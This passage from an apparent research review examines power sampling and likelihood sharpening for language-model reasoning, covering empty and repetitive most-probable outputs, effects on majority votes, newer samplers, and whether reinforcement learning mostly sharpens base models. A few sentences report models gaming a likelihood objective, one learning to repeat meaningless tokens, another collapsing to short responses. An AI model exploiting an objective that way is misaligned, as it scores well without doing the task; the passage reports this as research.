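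The other samplers have no better guarantee for long text, because the error bound that Ji and colleagues derive for rollouts has exponential constants.

For best-of-N, the bound requires only good coverage, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the coverage coefficient may be small on ordinary tasks. They cite studies in which repeated sampling usually produced a good response, as it did in their own tests. But those results show how often sampling finds any correct answer, and the coefficient depends on the probability of one exact text. A model could answer correctly half the time and still give each solution a probability of e⁻⁶⁰.

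The levelling-off of log-probability after 10 or 20 draws in those tests also does not show that the search had found y*, because the highest of N random scores rises slowly as N grows anyway. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with 10 draws, 2.2 with 50, and 3.2 with 1,000.

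## When is the most probable answer a bad one?

Finding a model's most probable response is useful only if that response is good. A language model's probabilities are estimates of which text is likely to come next, and bad text can be very likely. Huang and colleagues call log-probability a "stylized" self-reward and acknowledge a tacit assumption that the most probable response is useful. Karan and Du take their results as a sign that high likelihood is closely linked to strong reasoning. Earlier research on translation and story writing had found that more likely text is not always better, especially among the most probable texts.

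### Why longer responses lose

Each token multiplies a response's probability by at most 1, so adding text cannot make a response more probable. Plain sampling still produces long responses because they come in many versions whose probabilities add up. The power distribution raises each version's probability to the power α before they are added, which shrinks their total.

Suppose a model is equally likely to stop or to write ten more tokens, each a choice between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The longer reply then has 1,024 versions. Each extra token multiplies their combined weight by 0.9^α + 0.1^α, with the following effect:

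| Exponent α | Factor per extra token | Chance of the longer reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.885 | 22.9% |
| 2 | 0.820 | 12.1% |
| 4 | 0.656 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 0.430 | 0.02% |

With 100 extra tokens instead of ten, even an exponent of 1.5 would reduce the longer reply's chance to about five in a million.

The usual correction divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. This removes the penalty for length but brings a different problem, as three invented responses to the question about the discounted shirt show:

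| Response | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$48", with no working | 3 | −1.5 | −0.50 |
| A correct worked solution | 200 | −20 | −0.10 |
| One line repeated until the length limit | 2,000 | −40 | −0.02 |

The total ranks the bare wrong price first, and the average ranks the repeated line first. Predictable tokens raise the average whether or not they contribute anything. The average can also favour longer responses, because later tokens tend to be easier to predict. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that average log-probability rose steadily over the course of a response, which gave longer responses higher scores.

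*LBR* (2026), a paper on models that recommend products, objects that dividing by length treats all tokens as equally informative. Once a model has written the first words of a long product title, the rest may be almost certain. Those tokens raise the title's average even though they don't indicate whether the customer would want the product.

### Translation models with an empty best output

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find a translation model's most probable outputs. The search abandons a partial translation once its probability falls below that of the most probable complete translation found so far, since adding tokens can only lower it. They used this search to translate 2,169 English sentences into German.

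For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. The model gave more probability to stopping immediately than to any particular German sentence. This happened for nearly every source sentence longer than 40 tokens. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

Beam search, the standard method at the time, reached 30.3. It extends a fixed number of partial texts in parallel, ten in this case, and keeps the most probable ones at each step. Its translations were usable because it failed to find the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences.

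Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, use surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token, to explain how beam search can miss the most probable translation and return a better one. An empty translation contains one very surprising token, the end marker, while a full translation contains many mildly surprising ones. If the end marker has probability 0.0003 at the start, its surprisal is about 8 nats. A 20-token translation averaging 0.5 nats per token has a total of 10, so the empty text is more probable. But beam search with a beam width of ten drops the empty text at the first step if ten other opening tokens are more probable than the end marker.

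"If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?" proves that beam search is equivalent to an exact search with a very strong penalty on tokens more surprising than the best available choices. The paper connects this to a hypothesis from psycholinguistics that speakers prefer to spread information evenly through a sentence. Widening the beam weakens the penalty. For an English–French model, BLEU fell from 36.4 with a beam of 5 to 14.7 with a beam of 500, but adding explicit penalties on surprisal kept it near 36.

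### Text that repeats itself

Likelihood can also favour long text that repeats itself. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an early model with 762 million parameters, continue 5,000 web passages by up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times.

| Source of the text | Passages ending in repetition |
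|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% |
| Human writers | 0.28% |

Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, so once a loop has started, continuing it lowers the text's probability only slightly. Tokens in beam search's text typically had a probability of about 0.68 under the model, compared with 0.08 for human text. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this gap is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, the most probable text would not necessarily read like good writing even under a better model.

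Text from plain sampling rarely repeated but often became incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. This excludes unlikely tokens without pushing the text toward the most likely ones. Only 0.36% of the passages it produced ended in repetition.

Repetition can still occur with newer models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that, on AIME problems, the Markov chain sampler raised the share of responses ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

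### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

A bad response can be the most probable one even if the model has learned its training data perfectly. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical paper with 2^100 equally good possible abstracts. Suppose that one time in a trillion, the training data contain one of ten equally likely bad texts instead. Each bad text then has probability 10^−13, while each good abstract has only about 8 × 10^−31. Plain sampling would almost never return a bad text, even though each is more probable than any good abstract.

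At α = 2, the ten bad texts hold most of the probability in the power distribution, much as the stock reply did in an earlier example. Their share passes one half when α is about 1.7.

A different kind of noise has the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues also imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. The correct spelling is the most likely choice for every word, but plain sampling returns a story without errors about once in 38,000 attempts. If each word has ten equally likely misspellings, the power distribution with α = 2 returns an error-free story 88% of the time.

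Sharpening therefore removes mistakes that take many different forms, but amplifies those that are always the same. Slips in a long calculation are probably more like the misspellings, which may be one reason the method helps with mathematics. Empty replies, stock phrases and common misconceptions are more like the ten bad texts.

### What instruction tuning changed

Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable response to each of 1,000 ordinary instructions for three related 7-billion-parameter models. The response was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the original LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA trained further on instructions and full replies.

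Instruction tuning made empty outputs much rarer but left other faults. For 46 prompts, Alpaca's most probable response was a placeholder meaning there was no output. Guanaco's most probable response was often a piece of the prompt. Non-empty responses were often good. Most of LLaMA's were answers to factual questions that have a single answer, while the prompts that produced empty responses from the tuned models were generally more open-ended.

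These models date from 2023, but newer ones show related problems. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to produce responses with the highest possible likelihood under its original weights. Accuracy on MATH500 peaked at 63.5% during training and fell to 19.6% by the end. When they fixed the response length and left the end marker out of the likelihood, the final score was 60.0%, so most of the collapse came from rewarding short responses.

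Samplers that don't change the model's weights optimise likelihood less strongly, and their results were mixed. Power sampling and beam search improved two instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter models on moderately difficult mathematics tests. Both methods did worse than plain sampling with the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on contest problems from AIME and HMMT. Mittal and colleagues' experiments don't isolate how much of that drop came from length.

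### Confident mistakes

When a model's most probable answer is short and wrong, length is not the cause. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Sydney a probability of 0.6 and Canberra, the right answer, 0.4. Sharpening makes Sydney more likely, and an exponent of 4 reduces Canberra's probability to 0.165.

Sharpening can still improve average accuracy over many such questions. If a model is well calibrated, answers it gives a probability of 0.6 are right 60% of the time. Over 100 questions with the same 0.6–0.4 split, its more probable answer is therefore right on 60 and wrong on 40.

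| Exponent α | Accuracy on the 60 questions | Accuracy on the 40 questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 30.8% | 53.8% |
| 4 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 56.7% |
| 8 | 96.2% | 3.8% | 59.2% |

Overall accuracy rises toward 60%, but the model almost never answers the other 40 questions correctly. An average benchmark score would show only the improvement. With two possible answers, sharpening raises overall accuracy only if the more probable one is right more than half the time. If it were right on only 40 of the 100 questions, an exponent of 4 would lower overall accuracy from 48% to 43%.

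Sharpening also makes the output look more reliable than it is. At α = 4, a user who asked the same question repeatedly would get the more probable answer 83.5% of the time, although such answers are right on only 60% of questions. The original probabilities remain available, but someone who sees only the responses would overestimate the model's confidence.

Yang and colleagues found that, on real problems, power sampling gave more probability to correct answers on average, but even more to the strongest wrong answer.

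There is less evidence on factual questions than on mathematics, and it is not very encouraging. Song and colleagues gained almost nothing from self-grading on Natural Questions, and Zhou and colleagues found no benefit from the Markov chain on GPQA's science questions. Neither result shows whether the wrong answers were misconceptions or scattered guesses. A direct test would select questions on which a model's most probable answer is wrong and measure accuracy at several exponents.

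### From checkable answers to chat

Karan and Du hope that extra computation at sampling time will extend reasoning to tasks whose answers a program can't check. They report modest gains on AlpacaEval, but there seems to be little other published evidence on whether power sampling makes chat responses more helpful, honest or better written. The main reasons to doubt that it does are indirect.

Exact search did worst in Yoshida and colleagues' experiments when there were many good ways to word an answer, as there often are for a helpful reply to an open-ended request.

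Sharpening could make a model more or less honest. "I don't know" is a fixed phrase, so sharpening might make it replace scattered guesses, which would be an improvement if the model doesn't know the answer. But it might also replace good explanations, because their probability is also spread over many wordings.

There is some evidence that flattening the distribution, rather than sharpening it, improves style. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *PowerFlow* that training on human preferences already sharpens a model too much, because raters and reward models tend to favour typical text. They trained instruction-tuned models toward a flatter version of their original distribution (a power distribution with an exponent below 1) and report that creative writing became more varied and better. Their method changes the weights, so it doesn't test a training-free sampler, but the result suggests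 that a setting that helps with algebra may be wrong for stories.

### What the remedies assume

The simplest remedy is a moderate exponent. It works if repeated errors are rare enough that the exponent removes scattered errors before it amplifies the repeated ones. But one exponent can be mild for one question and extreme for another. Yang and colleagues show that for α close to 1, the KL divergence from the base model to the power distribution is approximately

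(α − 1)² / 2 × the variance of the responses' log-probabilities.

At α = 1.1, sharpening shifts a question's response distribution by about 0.125 nats if the responses' log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 5 nats, and by about 2 nats, or 16 times as much, if the standard deviation is 20. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which compares exponents from 1 to 16, therefore looks for an adaptive exponent instead of a fixed one.

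Yang and colleagues replace a response's log-probability with its rank u among the responses to the same question, from 0 for the least probable to 1 for the most probable. The bonus to a response's log-weight is proportional to 1 − (1 − u/m)² up to a chosen rank m, and constant above it. With m = 0.5, every response in the top half gets the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't favor the most probable response over the others in that half. This assumes that the order of the likelihoods is informative but that large gaps near the top aren't.

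Length normalisation assumes that a good response has a high average token probability. In Stahlberg and Byrne's tests on a subset of shorter sentences, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, still slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. It corrected the lengths, but the most probable translation was still not the best one. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to optimise average log-probability, accuracy improved at first, then fell as the model learned to repeat meaningless tokens.

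Their own method corrects for length inside the target distribution, with weights proportional to

p(y | x)^α / zⁿ,

where n is the number of tokens in the response and z is a number learned for each question. In the ten-token example at α = 4, setting z to 0.656 would restore the longer reply's chance to 50%. In their training runs, this kept both length and accuracy stable. It assumes that one rate per token can describe the length penalty for all responses to a question, although a routine step and a difficult one lose very different amounts of probability.

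Another option is to fix the length, or draw it from a chosen prior distribution, and sharpen only among responses of that length. This requires knowing roughly how long a good response should be. Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search reached a BLEU of 37.9 when they gave it the length of the human translation. Setting a minimum length worked less well, because many outputs were still far too short. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable texts of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, were nearly always fluent for their translation and story models.

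A length rule can't stop a model from copying the prompt, however. For LLaMA, Yoshida and colleagues used a separate classifier to steer beam search away from bad text. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis that includes these experiments, suggests that ruling out specific faults in this way is viable. But the classifier adds an outside judgement of quality, so the method isn't sharpening in the strict sense.

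Self-rewards other than likelihood avoid some of these problems. A model that grades its finished responses need not favour short text, and Davidson and colleagues note that models can sometimes recognise better writing than they can produce. Self-grading could therefore be more useful than likelihood for style, though such quality is hard to measure objectively. For facts, self-grading assumes that the model's knowledge is better when it grades than when it writes. This assumption probably fails for outdated facts, because new text usually states the current answer without saying that the old one is now wrong.

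## What does sharpening do to variety and majority votes?

A sampler can become more accurate on single responses while its majority votes become less accurate. Single-response accuracy is how often a draw is correct, but a vote over eight responses is correct only if the right answer comes up more often than any one wrong answer.

Suppose three of a model's trajectories reach the correct answer, each with probability 0.20, while one reaches a wrong answer with probability 0.35 and another reaches a different wrong answer with probability 0.05. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.60, and a majority vote over eight responses returns it 77% of the time. At α = 4, the power distribution gives the 0.35 trajectory about 76% of the probability and the three correct ones about 24% combined. A vote over eight responses then returns the correct answer only 6% of the time, and sampling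 more responses lowers that rate further.

Sharpening the total probability of each answer has the opposite effect. Raising the totals of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 to the fourth power and rescaling them gives the correct answer 90% of the probability, so single draws and majority votes are both more likely to be correct.

Pass@k barely reflects the damage. In this example, pass@8 falls only from 99.9% to 89%, because it depends on the total probability of correct responses and not on whether the wrong responses scatter over many answers or agree on one. Karan and Du's pass@k curves, and the rise in pass@k that Talwar and colleagues measured at α = 1.5, therefore show that sampling could still produce correct responses, but not that those responses would win a majority vote.

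Pass@k can even rise while the vote fails. Take a model with two correct trajectories at 0.20 each, one wrong trajectory at 0.25, and 35 others at 0.01 each, all with different wrong answers:

| Exponent α | Correct answer | Strongest wrong answer | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 25% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 55% | 43% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 45% | 55% | 99.2% |
| 8 | 25% | 75% | 90.1% |

At α = 4, a single response is more likely to be correct than under the base model, but the correct answer is no longer the most common one.

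This rise and fall fits Tomihari and Sato's covariance result. Raising α helps at first because most of the wrong responses are very unlikely. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* shows that for large α, the effect depends only on whether the most probable response is correct. In the example it is wrong, so accuracy eventually falls.

### What a vote estimates

A majority vote estimates which answer has the highest total probability. If the K voters are independent, there are A possible answers, and the most probable one leads the next by γ, the vote returns it with probability at least

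1 − (A − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2).

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves this for a different kind of vote and notes that the proof also covers self-consistency. The bound overestimates how many responses are needed. In the first example, with a lead of 0.25 and three answers, it takes 119 responses to guarantee 95%, although about 40 are enough in practice.

*PETS* (2026) defines the self-consistency rate as the probability that a majority vote over a finite number of samples gives the same answer as a vote over infinitely many. A high rate shows only that the vote usually returns the model's most likely answer. If that answer is wrong, adding samples makes the vote more likely to return it.

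*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) weights each vote by the model's own assessment of its confidence. The weights depend on a temperature setting, and a very high temperature brings back the plain vote. A vote under the power distribution can also be estimated from ordinary samples by weighting each response by its probability raised to the power α − 1.

At α = 2, that weight is the probability itself, so the probability-weighted vote that Wang and colleagues tried in 2022 was an early trial of much the same idea. It scored far below a plain count on GSM8K and, on three other tests, 4.5 to 10.6 points below a version that corrected the probabilities for length.

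### A vote of eight with power weights

Yang and colleagues tested this kind of weighting with α = 4 in August 2026, using three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters: Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B-Reasoning. The benchmarks were BigCodeBench (1,140 programming tasks), LiveAoPSBench (498 olympiad-level mathematics problems) and PHYSICS (503 university-level problems).

They drew eight responses per problem at temperature 1 and used the same eight for every method. For mathematics and physics, they added up the weights of responses with equivalent answers. Programs rarely match word for word, so for BigCodeBench they used ModeX, which picks a typical response from a graph of similarities. The table gives benchmark scores in per cent, and the last column shows the scores for their proposed fix.

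| Test | Model | One response | Plain vote | Power weights | Rank weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Nemotron | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| | Qwen3.5 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| | Ministral | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench | Nemotron | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| | Qwen3.5 | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| | Ministral | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| PHYSICS | Nemotron | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
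| | Qwen3.5 | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| | Ministral | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

Power weights did worse than a plain vote in seven of the nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. With Nemotron on mathematics and physics, they did worse than even a single response. The weights had no correction for length, so a preference for short responses may explain part of the loss, as it seems to in the 2022 experiment.

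The only gains were on BigCodeBench, for Qwen3.5 and Ministral. Voting helps less there because it is harder to detect when programs agree.

### Why the votes got worse

Yang and colleagues identify two causes. One, which they call coverage mismatch, is that sharpening concentrates probability on a few paths, while a vote needs support from many. In a representative setting, the correct answer's average share of the weight rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, but its average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 13.2 points to −7.2.

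These figures suggest that a single response decided nearly every vote. If one response holds all the weight, the correct answer leads by 100 points when that response is right and trails by 100 when it is wrong. With 46.4% right and 53.6% wrong, the average lead is exactly −7.2 points. This collapse happens easily at α = 4, where each response's weight is the cube of its probability. A response whose log-probability is 5 nats higher than another's gets about 3.3 million times the weight.

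So the power-weighted vote had in effect become best-of-8 by log-probability, which was slightly better than taking a response at random but discarded the information in the other seven.

The other cause is dose mismatch, which the variance formula in the previous section describes. The same exponent shifts the distribution over a problem's responses more when their log-probabilities vary more. At α = 4, if two responses differ by 0.5 nats, the likelier one gets 4.5 times the weight of the other. If they differ by 10 nats, it gets about ten trillion times the weight.

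*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* provides separate evidence that one exponent doesn't suit every problem. It tested Karan and Du's sampler on 20 MATH500 problems with exponents of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. One problem reached its best accuracy only at 16, while another was already at 100% with 2. Using an exponent of 2 for every problem gave an average accuracy 13 percentage points lower than using each problem's best exponent, and using 4 gave one 17 points lower. These gaps are somewhat inflated because the best of five noisy scores tends to overstate the true accuracy. The paper's own method sets the exponent for each problem from the relationship between log-probability and agreement among the sampled answers, and the paper reports that this gives higher accuracy than a fixed exponent.

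### How far the test applies to real power samples

The experiment reweighted ordinary responses, so it left out any highly probable response that the eight draws missed but a power sampler would have found. Yang and colleagues prove that a weighted pool and fresh draws from the power distribution converge to the same vote as the number of responses grows. But eight responses are far from that limit when one of them has almost all the weight.

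The weighting was also checked against real runs of the particle sampler from *Power-SMC*, using Qwen3.5-9B on 1,118 multi-step questions from MoreHopQA. One procedure ran the sampler eight times, with eight particles each time, and took a plain vote of the eight answers. The other ran it once and took a weighted vote of its eight final particles. The two procedures chose the same answer for 1,113 questions. The single run took 2.6 seconds per question, compared with 19.5 seconds for the eight runs.

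This is good evidence that one particle run can replace eight on those questions. It is weak evidence about the results in the table, because the particles came from the power sampler, not the base model. The questions were also easy for the model, which answered 91% correctly, so most methods would have agreed. A direct test would compare eight independent power samples with eight ordinary ones on the harder benchmarks.

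### Weighting by rank

The proposed repair, Relative-Rank SoftSat, is the rank-based bonus described in the previous section. Using ranks makes the dose similar across problems.

It improved on the plain vote in five of the nine settings, tied in one and did worse in three. The largest gain was 1.5 points and the largest loss was 1.0. Its improvement over power weights was much larger, at 17.5 points for Nemotron on LiveAoPSBench.

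The results stay close to those of a plain vote because the weights are nearly equal. With the published settings and eight responses, they range from 0.75 for the least probable response to about 1.15 for the most probable. A four-to-three majority could be overturned only if the three responses ranked near the top in probability and the four ranked at the bottom. On the two tests that count answers, the repair is therefore little more than a way to break ties. It prevents the harm that power weights cause, but there is little evidence that it improves on a plain vote.

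Higher strength settings may work better with larger pools of responses. For Ministral on BigCodeBench, the best setting rose from 0.25 with four responses to 2 with 32. The weighted vote beat the plain one at every pool size, but that comparison used whichever strength had scored best at each size.

### Letting more particles survive to vote

Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling, by Ahmadi and colleagues, keeps the power distribution as its target but changes how the particle sampler discards responses and how it picks an answer. Its resampling step, Chopthin, calculates a threshold a and treats each particle according to its weight w:

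- If w is below a, the particle survives with probability w/a, and its weight becomes a if it does.
- If w is between a and about 2.9a, the particle stays as it is.
- If w is higher, the particle splits into roughly w/(2.9a) copies, which share its weight.

The threshold is the value at which the expected number of particles stays the same. For six particles with weights 0.50, 0.20, 0.12, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, it is about 0.084. The lightest particle survives 36% of the time, compared with 18% under equal-weight resampling, and the heaviest usually gets two copies instead of three. On average, each particle's descendants still carry its original weight, so the target doesn't change.

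When the responses are complete, the method merges identical ones, groups those with equivalent answers, and returns the answer given by the largest number of distinct responses. For code, it runs the programs on test inputs that the model wrote and groups programs that behave the same way. The particles' weights only break ties, so the output is the winner of a vote rather than a sample from the power distribution.

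Ahmadi and colleagues tested each change separately with 32 particles and α = 2, on three models and five benchmarks. Averaged over the 15 combinations, accuracy was:

| | One draw by weight | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight resampling | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Chopthin | 56.3% | 58.1% |

Most of the gain came from voting. With voting, Chopthin beat equal-weight resampling in nine combinations of model and benchmark, tied in two and lost in four. Nearly half of its average advantage came from one combination, Qwen3-4B on GPQA.

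The full method also made its largest gain with that combination, scoring 40.4% against 29.8% for *Power-SMC*. But one ordinary response from the same model scored 39.9%, so most of the gain came from undoing damage caused by sharpening. On the other tests, Qwen3-4B with 32 particles and a vote was within 0.3 points of one ordinary response on MATH500 and GSM8K, 3.3 points worse on AIME, and 7.3 points better on HumanEval.

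The two Qwen2.5 models benefited more clearly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 81.4% on MATH500, against 77.0% for *Power-SMC* and 65.0% for an ordinary response.

The baselines don't include a vote of 32 ordinary responses, which is the comparison most relevant to the method's value. Ji and colleagues measured 78.9% for a vote of 16 with the same model and test. The setups differ, but the 2.5-point gap suggests that plain voting could account for much of the gain.

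### Sharpening answers instead

Other methods apply the exponent to the total probability of an answer instead of the probability of a single trajectory. Arzhantsev and colleagues use the fact that an answer's total probability raised to the power K, a whole number, is the chance that K independent lines of reasoning all reach that answer. Their decoder samples many lines of reasoning, then writes one answer token by token, multiplying together the probabilities that each candidate token has under K of those lines.

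A majority vote is hard to beat when a program can recognise equal answers. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B scored 84.5% with one response, 92.4% to 92.8% with this decoder, and 93.2% with a vote over 32 responses. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems, the decoder scored 34.3% to 34.9%, while a vote that matched programs by their text scored 30.9%. For Qwen3-4B on a stricter version of HumanEval, the decoder took about 3 minutes per problem at the longest length tested, while the Markov chain sampler took 115 minutes.

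*Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* extends this approach with one exponent for the reasoning and another for the answers. Its method, DMS, works as follows:

1. Grow 16 lines of reasoning with a particle sampler and a mild exponent, stopping before the answer.
2. Generate 32 candidate answers, each time picking a line of reasoning according to its weight and continuing from it.
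3. Compute each candidate's probability after all 16 lines of reasoning, and take the weighted average m.
4. Weight each candidate by m^(α_A − 1), where α_A is the answer exponent, and draw one.

The exponent in the last step is α_A − 1 because the second step already favours answers in proportion to m.

The reasoning exponent has to be close to 1 because, if it puts a wrong answer ahead of the correct one, the second exponent cannot reverse their order. In the opening example, a reasoning exponent of 2 would leave the correct answer with 49% and its main rival with 50%. Sharpening the answers would then widen the rival's lead. The experiments used reasoning exponents between 1.001 and 1.25.

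DMS also changes the particle sampler to preserve variety. It starts raising the exponent only after 1,024 tokens, and it chooses which particles to copy before drawing their next tokens, so the copies can diverge immediately. For AIME, it splits the particles into eight separate pairs, which guarantees that the final 16 have at least eight different ancestors.

### Where the gain from DMS comes from

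DMS had the highest average accuracy in all 12 combinations of three models and four tests, beating the best competitor by 0.3 to 10.1 points. Some of that lead does not come from sharpening. When a line of reasoning reaches its token limit, DMS closes it and prompts for an answer. Ordinary sampling and *Power-SMC* were run without this step, so their responses could run out of tokens before giving an answer.

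An experiment with Qwen3-8B on the 60 AIME problems shows how much this matters. An ordinary response was right 55.6% of the time. The variants of DMS gave these results, where the last column is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate:

| What the variant sharpens | Reasoning exponent | Answer exponent | Accuracy | Any of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 66.5% | 82.8% |
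| Answers | 1 | 4 | 76.9% | 82.8% |
| Reasoning | 1.005 | 1 | 71.8% | 78.3% |
| Both | 1.005 | 4 | 74.6% | 78.3% |
| Both, with separate pairs | 1.005 | 4 | 76.8% | 81.7% |

About half of the total gain came without any sharpening. Sharpening the answers produced the rest, and sharpening the reasoning as well added nothing. Even an exponent of 1.005 improved the average candidate but reduced the number of problems with at least one correct candidate. Keeping the particles in separate pairs only made up for that loss. The best variants differ by far less than one problem.

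Sharpening the reasoning may help a little elsewhere. With a slower, more thorough sampler, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on HumanEval rose from 95.1% without a reasoning exponent to 96.6% with an exponent of 1.05, a gain of two or three problems. Accuracy stayed near 96% even with an exponent of 4.

With Qwen3-8B on AIME, DMS was 5.6 points more accurate than the decoder of Arzhantsev and colleagues, which also gets a separate allowance for the answer. DMS took 875 seconds per problem, while the other decoder took 2,855. But DMS used exponents chosen separately for each model and test, while the other decoder used a fixed exponent of 4.

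The published scores do not show whether DMS or Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling performs better, because Ahmadi and colleagues turned off Qwen3-4B's long reasoning mode and the DMS experiments left it on. The methods also differ in what they count as the same answer. DMS calculates the probability of an exact string of tokens, so "1/2" and "0.5", or two programs that differ only in a variable name, are separate answers. Raising their probabilities to a power penalises a solution that can take many forms, just as trajectory sharpening does. This may be why the DMS experiments used their mildest answer exponent, 1.5, for programming. Grouping programs by their behaviour avoids the problem, but requires running them on suitable inputs.

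The DMS experiments also don't include plain majority voting as a baseline. In Arzhantsev and colleagues' tests, it was the best method on mathematics for all three model sizes.

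## How much of reinforcement learning's gain does sharpening recover?

Power sampling grew out of the hypothesis that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on responses the base model could already give. Karan and Du reasoned in their slides that if this is true, one should be able to write down the sharpened distribution and sample from it without training. They added in a footnote that how far sharpening dominates can depend on the setting.

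In the weak version of the hypothesis, training raises the probability of correct responses that the base model already produces, however rarely. In the strong version, training mainly favours responses that were already likely under the base model, as the power distribution does.

Suppose a base model writes one particular correct solution 1% of the time and one particular wrong solution 30% of the time. The correct one has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts. Training with a reward can raise that 1% many times over, because the checking program accepts only the correct solution. The power distribution with α = 4 instead cuts the odds of the correct solution against the wrong one from 1 to 30 to 1 to 810,000. If training makes this model reliable, the weak version of the claim holds and the strong version fails.

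### Base models catch up with enough attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for the weak version. It compares base models with trained ones on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

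They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through GRPO training on Omni-MATH, a set of hard competition problems. The scores below are for problems outside the training set.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
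| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Over the same steps, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, so much of the later training probably went into fitting those problems. The table is therefore stronger evidence that training adds little coverage than that it always removes some.

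On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's higher count. Yue and colleagues read its correct responses to the hardest problems and found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge clearly.

Their argument that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model also relies on perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Responses from the trained model had low perplexity under the base model. But they tested only two problems, and an unlikely token can be decisive while barely changing the average. In a 1,000-token response, replacing one token of probability 1 with a token of probability 0.001 raises perplexity by just 0.7% but makes the response a thousand times less likely.

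Yue and colleagues found that a different kind of training, on solutions written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, raised pass@k above the base model's at every k they plotted.

Newer evidence also supports the weak version. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong under greedy decoding before training but right afterward. It reports that the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. These were easy cases, since the base model solved them 23.5% of the time with a single random sample.

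Agent tasks are a harder test because they require calling tools over several turns, which base models have seldom seen in their training text. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pairs of base and post-trained models on three such tests. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the base version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 solved over 85% of tasks within 128 attempts, while the post-trained version solved 56%. Post-training raised the share of tasks the model always solved from 0% to 26%, but also raised the share it never solved from 12.4% to 44%.

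Oh and colleagues gave the base models a simple prompt and a more permissive parser for tool calls, while the post-trained models ran in each test's default setup with their long reasoning mode off. Post-training also includes more than reinforcement learning. The results are therefore weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself than those of Yue and colleagues.

### Why GRPO neglects rare solutions

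Formal proofs provide direct evidence for the strong version. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, whose checker verifies every step, so a lucky guess cannot pass. The GRPO-trained model had a higher success rate than the base model when each was allowed up to about 16 attempts per theorem, but a lower one with several hundred.

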